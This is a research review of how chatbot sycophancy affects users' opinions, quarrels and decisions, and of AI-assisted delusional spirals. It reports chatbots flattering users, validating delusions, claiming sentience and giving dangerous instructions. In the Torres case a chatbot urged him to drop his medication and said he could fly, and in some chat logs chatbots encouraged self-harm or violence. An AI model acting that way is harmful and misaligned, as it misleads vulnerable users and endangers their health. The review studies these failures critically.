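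*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, compared with the chat about pets. The questioning chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

These effects are small compared with those of chatbots instructed to persuade, which have moved opinions by about ten points. But most people already have an opinion on gun control, and those who start near either end of the scale have little room to become more extreme.

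The abstract by Rathje and colleagues states that the questioning chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, write more cautiously that chatbots with instructions to agree or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes in these experiments. In the third experiment, the researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and told some chatbots to supply facts and others only to validate or disagree. People who had talked to an agreeable chatbot ended up more extreme than people who had talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots supplied facts.

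Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Users may therefore not discount a chatbot's agreement, since they would first have to notice that it is one-sided. The agreeable chatbots also made participants more inclined to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

Burn-Murdoch reached a more hopeful conclusion in a March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He argued that the leading chatbots all nudge people away from the most extreme positions. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled people towards the centre-left, and Grok pulled them towards the centre-right. The chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Belief in these claims is more common among people who post on social media than in the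 general population.

Burn-Murdoch simulated changes in belief rather than measuring them in real people. According to James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), the method had language models play users, half of them with opinions taken from survey data, and discuss politics with each chatbot. The analysis then calculated each user's new opinion as 80 per cent of the old one plus 20 per cent of the chatbot's answer.

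Like the other averaging models, such a formula can only move a user towards the chatbot, so a hardliner who gets a milder answer always becomes more moderate. If users move 20 per cent of the way, someone at 10 on a ten-point scale who gets an answer at 6 ends up at 9.2. Burn-Murdoch justified the 20 per cent with the large British persuasion experiments. Rosen-Birch also objects to that figure, because the chatbots in those experiments had instructions to persuade.

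In the analysis, the chatbots' answers were still less extreme than the opinions of hardliners on both sides, and Burn-Murdoch reports that this held even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. That check at least partly addresses Rosen-Birch's complaint that the analysis ignores sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chatbots shift their answers towards a user's stated party, which is compatible with Burn-Murdoch's result because an answer can move towards a hardliner's opinion and remain much less extreme. Whether a pull towards the centre-left or centre-right makes a user more moderate depends on where the user starts, and a person exactly in the middle would move away from the midpoint.

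Chatbots can also reduce hostility between parties if researchers design them to. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 took on a party identity. Conversations reduced polarization when the chatbot defied partisans' expectations by disagreeing with its own side or agreeing with the other. Polarization here included dislike of the other party as well as differences of opinion. Few people talk to a chatbot that announces its party, so this is weak evidence about everyday use.

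### Quarrels with other people

Chatbots very often side with users who ask about their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases where an internet forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, which included faking a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a difference in percentage points.

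Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four quarrels from the forum, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

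| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects. Of the participants who received disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the quarrel, compared with 50 per cent of those who received approving replies. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because participants knew much more about their own quarrels than the chatbot did.

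The experiments had no neutral group, so a difference of one point could mean that approval made people surer they were right, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. The researchers did try neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

Another experiment suggests that disapproval contributed a good deal. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one among 1,099 people who considered a conflict. After one conversation, the agreeable chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less well. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as thinking oneself in the right, so both results could hold.

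The comparison with disapproval still matters in practice. Suppose a woman has refused to help her brother move house, and the friend she would normally ask about it would tell her to apologize. If she asks an approving chatbot instead, she misses that correction, even if the chatbot leaves her no surer that she was right. The approving chatbot in the live conversations endorsed users about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, so it was less artificial than one told to validate users' political views.

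### Decisions about money, risk and strangers

The strongest evidence that chatbots make people more moderate comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. In March 2026 they had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30 compiled by other researchers. Participants had to, for example, divide savings between a bank account and a stock fund, estimate a tax bill, and say how much they supported a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation.

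In one decision, participants had 3 dollars and could send any part of it to a stranger. The stranger would receive double the amount sent, but there was a 10 per cent chance that the money would get lost on the way. Before deciding, participants said whether they were leaning towards sending little or a substantial amount. In some rounds they decided immediately, and in others they first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had either ordinary instructions or the same instructions plus one sentence telling it to help users feel confident about their leaning and their reasons.

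The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other. Without a chatbot, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely choices vary. With the ordinary chatbot, it was about 0.22 smaller, a reduction of roughly a fifth, and the two groups had moved toward each other by almost equal amounts. With the more agreeable chatbot, the gap did not differ significantly from the gap without a chatbot.

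The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' own measures. It tended to agree with participants and flatter them in all 30 decisions, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported what the participant already leaned towards. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart.

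The effect may be smaller than 0.22. Three of the 30 decisions offered only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. Almost everyone who leans towards one of two options will choose it, so nearly any change of mind narrows the gap. For those three decisions, the researchers also ran the analysis with people's certainty about which option was best instead of their choice. This lowered the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.13, after adjusting for differences between people and decisions.

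In decisions with a correct answer, people who had used the ordinary chatbot made slightly smaller errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. This suggests that their choices didn't become more alike merely because the chatbot confused them. People also don't seem to have recognized the flattery and reacted against it. If they had, more flattery should have narrowed the gap further, which it didn't.

People's choices became more moderate, but people became more confident in them. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, they rated their final choice as more likely to be the best one, both for decisions with a correct answer and for matters of taste. The more agreeable chatbot raised that confidence further, although it seemed to reduce errors by less. A study that recorded only the choices would have missed this added confidence. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly polarize people's certainty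 about the side they had originally leaned towards, which is a separate measure.

These decisions were also unfamiliar to most participants, who had formed their leanings only a minute or so before. Few people see how they would divide $3 with a stranger as part of their identity, or would resent a chatbot for raising a point on the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a person's identity or ego is at stake. They found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, but their moral decisions involved small payments and hypothetical policies rather than personal conflicts, such as a falling-out with a sister.

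### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparison groups are set side by side.

| Experiment | Chatbot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | No special instructions | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Opinions 2.68 points more extreme |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary instructions | No chatbot | Gap between the two sides 0.22 standard deviations smaller |
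| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build confidence | No chatbot | No significant change in the gap |
| Cheng and colleagues, real quarrels | Approving | Disapproving chatbot | 1.04 points surer of being right |

An ordinary chatbot did not make people more extreme in either of the two experiments that compared it with something other than an opposing chatbot. In one, people's extremity did not change after talking to the ordinary chatbot, but it increased slightly when the chatbot was also instructed to agree with them. In the other, the ordinary chatbot made people more moderate, and the one instructed to agree left their extremity unchanged. So sycophancy seems to push people towards more extreme views, but in a brief conversation with an ordinary chatbot, other features of the replies can outweigh it.

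The reasons a chatbot gives seem to matter more than its compliments. Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of considerations supporting the user predicted the change in the gap better than any other feature of the chatbot's replies they examined, and that flattery was the weakest predictor. The two teams studied different subjects with different methods, so their agreement is good evidence.

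A chatbot can mostly support people's leanings and still move them the other way, probably because people already know most of the reasons for their own side. Suppose the chatbot gives the man with the mould three reasons to blame the mould and two to blame his late nights and stressful job. He has been thinking about the first three for weeks, but the other two are new to him, so everything he learns points away from the mould. The unwarned users simulated by Chandra and colleagues lack this protection against becoming more extreme, because they count every reply as new evidence.

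Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two other explanations. A little validation may make people more willing to listen to an objection, and users may have learned to discount a chatbot's enthusiasm, as employers discount a glowing reference. Their experiment can't separate these from the first explanation.

Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62 per cent supported the user, compared with 77 per cent for the more agreeable one. A straight line through the two results suggests that a chatbot would start to push people's views apart once about 80 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user. This estimate extrapolates from only two averages, and the threshold could be quite different for politics or quarrels.

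Most chatbots seem to start conversations below that level. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and about two-thirds were less sycophantic than their ordinary chatbot. But those tests covered only the first reply to a new user. Memory profiles made several models more agreeable in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, so someone who returns every day to a chatbot with memory may hear a much more one-sided selection of reasons than the participants in these experiments did.

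### Which chatbots people choose

Experiments that assign people an agreeable chatbot at random will underestimate the problem if people choose agreeable chatbots as they choose agreeable newspapers. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those people were more likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were about 13 per cent more willing to return to a chatbot that had approved of their conduct than to one that had not.

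Conlon and Schwardmann found a limit to this preference. People rated the more agreeable chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, and only the first two are clearly distinguishable from chance. But the ordinary chatbot already flattered people and agreed with them. The simplest way to reconcile the results is that people like agreement up to about the level companies now supply, and gain nothing from more. This fits another of their findings, that sycophancy shows no significant trend among models released since 2024.

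They also checked whether people tend to use chatbots for the decisions where a chatbot would polarize them. Participants did not ask for a chatbot more often in those cases, and those who used AI at least weekly became more moderate than those who used it less. Perhaps regular users are better at getting information out of a chatbot or ignoring its praise. The researchers did not assign anybody to use chatbots regularly, so it is also possible that people who are open to other views use them more.

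### Experiments that last for weeks

None of the main experiments on extremity had participants return for another conversation on a later day. Participants in the studies by Rathje and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues each had one conversation or read one reply. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study had six or seven conversations, but all within about an hour and each about a different decision. The moderating effect was about the same in the first five decisions as in the last five. Burn-Murdoch's analysis had no human participants.

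Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to testing repeated agreement. They assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks on personal subjects, such as whether to end a friendship or give up on a bad habit. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, so that agreement could do harm.

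Participants rated how certain they were of their views after each conversation. People with the agreeable chatbot were more certain than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. Their certainty did not rise over the three weeks. Compared with the neutral group, they were no less intellectually humble at the end and did not rate themselves more favourably relative to the average person. Rathje and colleagues had found that people rated themselves more favourably after one political conversation. That effect may fade with time, or people may find it less flattering to discuss their bad habits than their politics.

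This is evidence against a rapid spiral among ordinary users. But participants picked a subject for each session from a list of 16, so they may not have returned to the same belief, and the chatbot kept no memory between sessions. The researchers also didn't measure political opinions or beliefs about facts, so the results can't show what would happen to the man with the mould, who brings the same suspicion to a chatbot that remembers it.

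Other long trials have also measured mainly how people feel or how they use the chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Rani and colleagues tested beliefs, but about new headlines each time. The Talk2AI paper does not establish whether its participants' opinions became more extreme.

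*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) hints that the type of conversation affects how its effects develop over time. People who kept to their own side in the dialogues softened their political attitudes immediately. Those who had to produce arguments for the other side may have become better at seeing its perspective only later, but with a more lasting effect. The researchers call this delayed effect exploratory because the sample was small and the group without AI was not a reliable baseline.

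Short experiments could also understate the problem. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University who had no part in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). Calacci regards the results of those experiments as a rough minimum.

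Compared with the neutral group, people who used the agreeable chatbot for three weeks became more inclined to seek personal advice from it relative to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. The chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as their friends did, but it seldom told them they were wrong, which friends might have done.

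## Delusions that user and chatbot sustain together

In the experiments on ordinary users, opinions moved by a few points on a scale. A small number of chatbot users have changed their beliefs much more. Over days or weeks, they became convinced that they had discovered a new physics, that the chatbot had come alive, or that the world was a simulation, while the chatbot agreed and added details.

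Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion if it stays fixed no matter what evidence the person sees against it. A man who wrongly blames mould for his tiredness is not deluded if a clear test result could change his mind. Delusions can occur alone or as part of psychosis, a state in which people may also hallucinate, think in a disorganized way and struggle with daily life.

"AI psychosis" is a popular term, not a diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, explains that it describes reports of psychotic symptoms that began or got worse while someone was using a chatbot. The term doesn't identify a separate illness or a cause. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, most respondents rejected it as a diagnosis but took the concern behind it seriously. Some researchers prefer "AI delusions", which names a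 symptom.

*Folie à deux* ("madness of two") is an older term for two people who share a delusion and keep each other convinced of it. In the classic form, one of them already has the delusion and passes it on to a close companion. With a chatbot and its user, it can be hard to tell where the idea started.

### The case of Eugene Torres

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on Torres, an accountant in New York who had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions. That May, soon after a painful breakup, he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot replied that many people sense something staged about the world, and asked whether reality had ever seemed to glitch. Torres answered that it hadn't really, but that he did feel something was wrong with the world. The chatbot's replies grew longer and more rapturous, and it soon told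 him that he was one of a group of souls placed in false worlds to wake those worlds from within.

Torres now wanted to know how to escape, and told the chatbot which drugs he was taking. It told him to stop his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and see as little of other people as possible. He did all of this. He then asked whether he would fly if he jumped off the top of a 19-storey building fully believing he could. The chatbot assured him he would not fall, as *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* also reports.

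Torres brought up the topic, expressed a vague unease, and asked a series of questions, each time assuming the previous answer was true. The chatbot gave him instructions and a story in which he had a special role. Neither started with a fully formed delusion to pass on. The idea came up out of curiosity, before Torres believed it, a step that the ideal-Bayesian model leaves out.

The two accounts differ on how Torres's delusion ended. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, it lifted after he asked follow-up questions. In Hill's account, Torres accused the chatbot of lying, and it said that it had manipulated him and a dozen other people and was now reforming its morals. He believed that too. This confession was no more reliable than the chatbot's earlier replies, since it was another dramatic story that fitted what he had just said.

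Torres and his mother told Hill that he had no history of mental illness that might cause such a break with reality. But ketamine can make the world seem unreal, and he had also changed his medication and cut himself off from other people. After he followed the chatbot's instructions, nobody could separate the effects of its words from those of the drugs and the isolation.

### Theories of mutual reinforcement

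*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) describes a loop that could produce such cases. A user tells the chatbot about a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and returns with a firmer version, which becomes part of the context and influences the next reply. Meanwhile, the user may grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the people who would object. Two of the researchers had seen similar patterns among patients in British mental health clinics.

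They call this process bidirectional belief amplification. They expect people with some mental health conditions to be at greater risk. People with psychosis, for example, tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence, and someone with social anxiety may prefer a companion who never rejects them.

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user saying that their coworkers had not invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers gave the users different levels of paranoia and the chatbots six different personas, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. After ten turns, a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

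Higher paranoia in a user's message predicted higher paranoia in the chatbot's reply, with a coefficient of 0.450. The coefficient from chatbot to user was 0.374. Both estimates control for how paranoid each side had already been. They show that each side followed the other, which can lower paranoia as well as raise it. With the same coefficients, a calm chatbot would make a paranoid user calmer.

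The simulation shows that GPT-4o-mini adapts to paranoia in the text it reads, which fits the other evidence on how models drift towards users. It can't show how a frightened person would react, because the simulated user was itself a language model. The researchers also assigned the chatbots their attitudes.

In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) describe three tendencies on the chatbot's side of the loop. It reuses the user's words and sentence patterns (linguistic alignment), produces new material from the user's own history and ideas (which they call hyperpersonalized generation), and behaves sycophantically. They propose that these tendencies combine into an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced one.

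The case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, illustrates the distinction between agreeing and elaborating. Augustin and colleagues recount from press reports that when Soelberg asked ChatGPT to scan a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages, it claimed to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A merely sycophantic reply would have agreed that the receipt looked suspicious. When his mother was angry that he had switched off a printer they shared, the chatbot suggested that she was reacting like someone protecting a surveillance device. Both replies gave him a new reason to distrust a particular person.

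A chatbot will also continue a conversation long after a friend would have changed the subject or gone to bed. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent over 300 hours in conversation with one. They consider *folie à deux* a useful metaphor for this loss of correction, but only a metaphor, because a chatbot has no delusion of its own to pass on. There is separate evidence for each of the three tendencies, but the idea that they combine to cause delusions is still a hypothesis.

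The philosopher Lucy Osler approaches the same cases through distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend into the tools people use, such as a notebook they rely on to remember things. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler argues that people who rely on a chatbot to think, remember and tell the story of their lives can come to hallucinate with it, whereas the usual complaint is that chatbots hallucinate at users by making false claims. This can happen when the chatbot introduces an error, or when it affirms and develops one of the user's.

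Osler's main example of the second kind is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. He had told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed, a response he could not have got from writing his plan in a notebook. Osler argues that chatbots are unusually seductive because they work as a tool for thinking and also seem to be another person who shares the resulting view of the world. This explains well why such a belief might feel shared, but it does not predict how many users will develop one.

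### Chat logs from 19 people

The most detailed evidence comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by Jared Moore and colleagues, examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, or whose families reported it. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message for 28 features, such as whether it expressed romantic interest. The model's labels matched the majority judgement of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time in a sample of 560.

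Nine of the 19 logs included new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2 per cent they claimed or implied that they were sentient.

Moore and colleagues describe a common pattern in which the chatbot rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and then told the user how important it was. In one example, a user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient, and the chatbot called this a huge potential angle for research and philosophy.

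They also report signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, giving the share as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Either figure is hard to interpret because the researchers did not apply the same labels to the chats of people who had come to no harm. One of the signs was summarizing what the user had said, which a good listener also does.

Romantic talk and talk of consciousness tended to occur together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued, on average, more than twice as long after messages with romantic content as after other messages. Romantic talk may keep people engaged, or people who are already deeply engaged may be more likely to talk this way.

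One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. As with Torres, the idea appeared in the conversation before the person believed it. A chatbot could miss this change, because a user who has stopped pretending may keep writing the same kind of sentences.

The chatbots responded inconsistently when users expressed thoughts of self-harm or violence. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 per cent. One of the 19 participants died by suicide. Users also expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages, and the chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7 per cent of those cases. The paper gives two figures for how often they encouraged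 it, 17 per cent in one passage and one-third in others.

### Four pathways of influence

Labels on single messages don't show who was influencing whom. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Ashish Mehta and colleagues investigated this using the logs of 19 people from the same project, which contained 390,447 messages in their version. Each message had one label for whether it endorsed a delusion. By this measure, 15.3 per cent of the users' messages and 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' were delusional. Their statistical model predicts each label from the labels of earlier messages in the same conversation.

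Influence can follow four pathways. A delusional message from the user can make the chatbot's later messages more likely to be delusional, and a delusional message from the chatbot can have the same effect on the user's. Each side's messages can also influence its own later messages. The model estimates how strong each influence is and how quickly it fades.

It measures strength in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that a message is delusional. Separate influences can be added together on this scale. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, and adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7.

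The half-life is the number of turns it takes an influence to fall by half, counting only messages from the side being influenced. With a half-life of 0.46 turns, 22 per cent of the influence remains after one turn and 5 per cent after two. With a half-life of 2.52 turns, about three-quarters remains after one turn and about a quarter after five.

| Pathway | Strength, log-odds | Half-life, turns | Odds that the next message is delusional | Average influence across the logs, log-odds |
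|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

In the model's equations, every influence fades for one turn before it first acts, so the 5.68 has fallen to about 1.25 by the time it affects a reply. The odds in the fourth column include this fading.

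For an average participant at the start of a conversation, the estimates imply that the chatbot has about a 7 per cent chance of writing a delusional message. If the user has just written one, the chance rises to about 21 per cent. If the chatbot's reply is delusional, the chance that the user's next message is delusional rises from about 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users is weaker but lasts longer. Both influences mostly fade within three turns, but from about the third turn on, the chatbot's remaining influence is larger than the user's.

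Summed over all later turns, a single delusional message from a user influences the chatbot more (about 1.6 log-odds) than one from the chatbot influences the user (about 0.9). But the chatbots had more influence on average, mainly because they wrote more than twice as many delusional messages (59,822, compared with the users' 27,677).

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the largest on average and lasted longest. It multiplied the odds of a delusional statement by more than seven in about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, while users' influence on themselves did so in only 2.8 per cent of theirs. When the chatbot's influence on itself was high, it tended to stay high for up to 17 of the chatbot's messages, compared with only about four for the user's influence on the chatbot.

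The estimates also show that after a long run of its own delusional messages, a chatbot would have about an 80 per cent chance of continuing in the same way even if the user had stopped, compared with about 50 per cent for a user in the same position. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. So a chatbot that avoids flattery in its first reply may still be unsafe if it cannot abandon a mistake.

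This is the best evidence so far that one concession by a chatbot makes the next more likely, but it is a correlation. Conversations about a sentient AI usually stay on that topic for many messages, which would produce a similar pattern even if earlier concessions had no effect on later ones. Deleting the chatbot's concessions from the transcripts would help to distinguish their effect from that of the topic.

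The model also resets to zero at the start of each conversation. Half of the conversations in the collection had 14 messages or fewer, and people often continued the same story in a new chat. The estimates therefore describe how influence builds up within a conversation and leave out whatever stored memory and the user's own memory carried over from one conversation to the next.

### Whether the delusions would have developed anyway

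People have had delusions about new technology for at least a century. A paper from 1919 describes patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was acting on them, sometimes through invisible wires attached to the bed. Radio, television and satellites later appeared in similar delusions without necessarily causing them. A sceptic can therefore argue that today's patients would have become deluded anyway, and that the chatbot only supplied the content.

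Some clinical cases support this view. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. Doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication before he began spending most evenings alone with an AI.

In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a patient used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience, and the chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening enhanced by AI. The doctors attributed the psychosis to a drug, as the title indicates. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers it equally plausible that chatbot use causes psychosis and that people who are already vulnerable use chatbots more intensively, which then makes their condition worse.

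In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues reported the case of a patient who became psychotic during heavy chatbot use, recovered, and relapsed after both returning to the chatbot and stopping antipsychotic medication. When a symptom returns along with a suspected cause, that is usually good evidence for the cause, but stopping the medication could explain this relapse just as well.

Mehta and colleagues tested one version of the sceptic's argument. If chatbots merely echo a delusion that is developing on its own, their messages should not help predict the user's next message once the user's earlier messages are known. The researchers compared a two-way model with a one-way model that left out the pathway from chatbot to user. The two-way model fitted the data much better, by a margin far too large for chance. In these logs, users were more likely to write something delusional after the chatbot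 had done so, even when their own recent messages were taken into account.

The size of that margin mostly reflects the amount of data. Across the roughly 181,000 user messages, the two-way model gave each correct label less than 1 per cent more probability on average. The link from chatbot to user is clear, but it adds only a little to what a user's own earlier messages already predict.

A chatbot's delusional messages may come before a user's without causing them. If a user hasn't slept for two nights, for example, both sides may write more delusional messages that evening, with the chatbot's often coming first because it writes more of them. Part of the link could also come from how the messages were labelled. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, so it may have marked an ambiguous user message as delusional because the chatbot's previous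 message clearly was. Human raters judged that about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not.

The choice of participants also limits the conclusion. They joined because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. The study had no control group of people with similar beliefs who used a chatbot that disagreed with them or used none. The logs therefore can't show how many intensive users remain well, or what would have happened to these 19 people without ChatGPT.

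Proof that the chatbot influences users' messages would only partly answer the sceptic's objection. Someone who is already deluded may adopt the chatbot's version of events and write about it at length, and each of those messages would count as influence. The labels record what people wrote, not how firmly they believed it. Researchers would also need to know whether the chatbot made the delusion more likely, stronger or longer-lasting, as well as changing its content.

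It would be unethical to give vulnerable people a chatbot that encourages delusions just to study its effects. But companies often release new versions to some users before others. If a company chose the first group at random and the new version challenged false beliefs more often, researchers could check whether fewer people in that group later showed signs of delusion than among users who still had the old version. Nobody would be exposed to a worse version than they already had.

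Chatbots have endorsed delusions, added to them and sometimes given dangerous instructions based on them. These replies can do harm regardless of what first made the person ill. But no published case yet proves that a chatbot caused a delusional illness in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, as Augustin and colleagues acknowledge.

### How often it happens

Nobody knows how many people have developed delusions with a chatbot's help. The available figures count different things.

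OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, that would be about 560,000 people.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues, whose study is cited in the review by Augustin and colleagues, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could severely distort a user's view of reality. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) used more than three years of patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

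| Source | Number | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | 0.01% | Messages | The same signs |
| Sharma and colleagues | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 million conversations | Severe potential to distort reality |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 | 215,712 mental health patients | Chatbot use that made psychosis worse |

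OpenAI's figure counts users who show signs of psychosis, regardless of what the chatbot said to them. People with psychosis use ChatGPT for the same reasons as everyone else, and some of them would mention their symptoms to any listener. The company also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, which can outnumber correct detections when a condition is rare. For example, if one user in 10,000 has such symptoms, and a detector finds that person but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, about ten of every eleven people it flags will not have the symptoms.

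But a user who calmly discusses a new theory of physics for three weeks may never show signs of an emergency. The company's estimate could therefore overcount people with psychosis or mania and still miss many delusional spirals.

The Vanderbilt figure is probably too low, since it includes only patients who reached the hospital's services, told someone about the chatbot and had a clinician who wrote it down. Bergson and colleagues' 0.013 per cent is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are shares of all ChatGPT users in a single week. The two therefore have little in common, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

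In 18 of the 28 cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. In only three did it appear to have set off new symptoms in someone who had been healthy. Seventeen of the patients were having their first episode of psychosis, a much higher share than among patients whose chatbot use was harmless. People may be most easily influenced early in the illness, though clinicians may also ask more questions about a first episode.

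Bergson and colleagues also point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular contributed to them, because more than half of the period they searched came after that date and far more people were using chatbots by then.

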